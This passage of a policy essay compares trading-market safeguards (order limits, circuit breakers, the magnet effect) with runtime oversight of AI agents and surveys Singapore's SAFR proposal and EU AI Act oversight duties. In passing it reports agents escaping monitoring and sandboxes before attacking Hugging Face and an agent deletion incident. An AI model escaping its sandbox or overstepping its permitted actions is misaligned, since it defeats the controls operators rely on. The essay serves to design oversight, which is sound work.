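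After trading, a firm must compare its records with those of exchanges and other partners. This can reveal errors that an internal system does not show, much as comparing counts from two sources can reveal agent sessions that escaped monitoring. Once a year, the firm must assess and validate its algorithms, governance and controls. This includes testing whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months. Such a test is designed to reveal problems like the one at Knight, whose monitoring screen became unreliable under heavy load.

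The US and European rules therefore combine checks on every order with system-level monitoring. They don't require a firm to prove that its software almost never makes mistakes. Checks on single orders catch obvious errors, limits on totals catch repeated small ones, and staff deal with patterns that neither covers.

### Do halts and limits work?

The five-second pause in 2010 is encouraging but weak evidence that pauses help, because nobody knows what prices would have done without it. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening would give traders time to step in as buyers and sellers instead of racing to trade first. The 2010 pause applied only to the futures market, and other securities kept falling, which shows that stopping one part of a connected system may not be enough.

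In March 2020, falls in the S&P 500 triggered market-wide trading halts on four days. A working group of US exchanges and other market participants later concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. However, the group had no similar market without halts to compare with, and the exchanges were assessing a mechanism they operated.

Halts can also encourage the trading they are meant to restrain. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in an economic model that traders may trade earlier if they fear a halt will stop them from trading later. Economists call it the magnet effect when this rush pushes the price towards the threshold for a halt.

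*The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found evidence that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange accelerated as they approached the upper daily limit, but only weak evidence that they did so near the lower limit. Acceleration alone cannot show why people traded, and Taiwan's daily limits worked differently from a short market-wide halt.

In January 2016, China began halting trading for 15 minutes when a major share index fell 5% and closing the market for the day when it fell 7%. On 4 and 7 January, the market reopened after the first halt and the index reached the second threshold within minutes. The regulator suspended the system after four trading days. The two thresholds were so close together that traders had good reason to sell quickly after the first halt. But the market was already falling for other reasons, so we can't tell from this episode how much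 of the fall the halts caused.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues found in a theoretical model that the prospect of a trading halt can lower prices and increase volatility, which makes the halt more likely. The evidence as a whole suggests that the design of a halt matters, including the distance between its thresholds, but it does not identify a threshold that works everywhere.

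It is unclear how much of this applies to AI agents. The magnet effect requires participants who know about the limit and benefit from acting before it is reached. An agent that is given its remaining budget might similarly rush to finish a task before the budget runs out, but studies of traders cannot show whether it would. A pause helps a market by giving new buyers time to arrive, whereas an operator's pause of its own agents mainly gives people time to investigate.

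### Where the analogy breaks down

The biggest difference between trading orders and the actions of AI agents is that orders are easier to check. An order has a price and a size, and software can compare both with fixed limits almost instantly. An agent's email may be harmful because it contains a confidential sentence or goes to the wrong client, and an agent's change to a program may remove a necessary security check. To catch these problems, a reviewer has to understand the content and its context, which takes longer and is less accurate than comparing numbers.

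Some agent actions have useful numbers attached, such as the value of a payment. Caps on these numbers would limit the damage from an agent that repeated a mistake thousands of times, as Knight's router did, but would not necessarily stop a failure like the PocketOS deletion.

Financial losses are also often easier to limit afterwards than the harm from a leaked secret, which an operator cannot take back once an outsider has read it. A trader with an unwanted position can usually make the opposite trade, and exchanges sometimes cancel trades. After the flash crash, they cancelled those at the most extreme prices. After Knight's failure, they cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight still had to sell or buy back most of its position at a loss.

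Markets also have a natural place for checks, because orders reach an exchange through a broker with a known connection. An AI agent might use a browser, a command line and several outside services, sometimes with its user's own credentials, so the operator has to build a gateway that every important action passes through and make sure the agent cannot bypass it. The agents that escaped their sandboxes before attacking Hugging Face show how difficult this can be.

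Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue that existing rules for financial models assume that algorithms are fixed and well specified, and that validating them once is enough. Agents that learn, interact and develop unexpected patterns of behaviour do not fit these assumptions. But Knight's failure came from conventional code, so even a fixed algorithm needs to be checked again when the system around it changes.

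The analogy between electronic trading and AI agents best supports using several independent limits that do not require the software to judge its own behaviour. Its weakest part is the assumption that a simple rule can detect a dangerous action.

### From trading rules to AI agents

Singapore has begun to adapt these ideas to agents in finance. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that on 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper with banks and technology companies. Its framework is called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to FinTech Global's *MAS moves to rein in autonomous AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS and its partners did this work because agents act too quickly for hands-on human oversight to be practical.

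SAFR describes how a financial institution can authorise an agent's action, send it for human review and record the decision before the action takes effect. Fintech News Singapore lists payments, trading orders and credit approvals among the actions it could cover. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes this as a shift from assessing models to controlling them as they act. The approach resembles the checks on trading orders, but approving credit requires more judgement than checking an order against a price limit.

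SAFR is a non-binding industry proposal. The Business Times column on human oversight welcomes its detail but points out that the policies governing agents still change much more slowly than the agents act. When the columnist asked a senior banker whether an agent's authority could change in real time with conditions, the banker said the question needed more analysis. Trading systems can recalculate a customer's remaining credit after every order, but it is harder to reassess whether an agent should still be allowed to make a complex decision.

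Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a broader document, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. This voluntary framework recommends limiting agents' access in advance, requiring human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions, and monitoring agents after deployment. It also warns that people may trust automated systems too much, and advises organisations to check whether human oversight remains effective. Each organisation decides which actions are important enough to need approval and how to measure the effectiveness of oversight.

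The relevant duties in the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess people's creditworthiness, so they don't cover many ordinary coding agents. The duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

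Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limitations, ignoring or reversing its output, and stopping it safely. The Act also asks providers to make overseers aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output. It does not require a person to approve each action. A stop button would satisfy only part of the article if nobody could tell when to press it.

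Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

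Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data about a system's performance throughout its life. If customers share the necessary data, a provider can look for the same problem across many of them, which could reveal correlated failures that no customer would notice alone. But the article covers review after the system is in use, and does not require the provider to check each action.

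| Rules | Measurable requirements | Left to firms or operators |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Yearly review and certification | Price, size, credit and capital limits |
| US price bands and halts | Percentage thresholds and length of each pause | How firms prepare for a halt |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Alerts within five seconds, stress tests at twice peak volume, yearly validation | Order limits and how quickly staff must act |
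| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 72 | Logs for at least six months, and confirmation by two people for certain uses of remote biometric identification | Most review methods, stopping times and measures of effectiveness |

The trading rules are more precise about timing and testing, but none of the rules in the table limits the share of dangerous actions that reviewers may miss. The AI Act's requirement that oversight be effective could still rule out a reviewer who misses most of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. Until regulators or technical standards set such a limit, an operator has to decide what miss rate is acceptable for each type of action and justify it.
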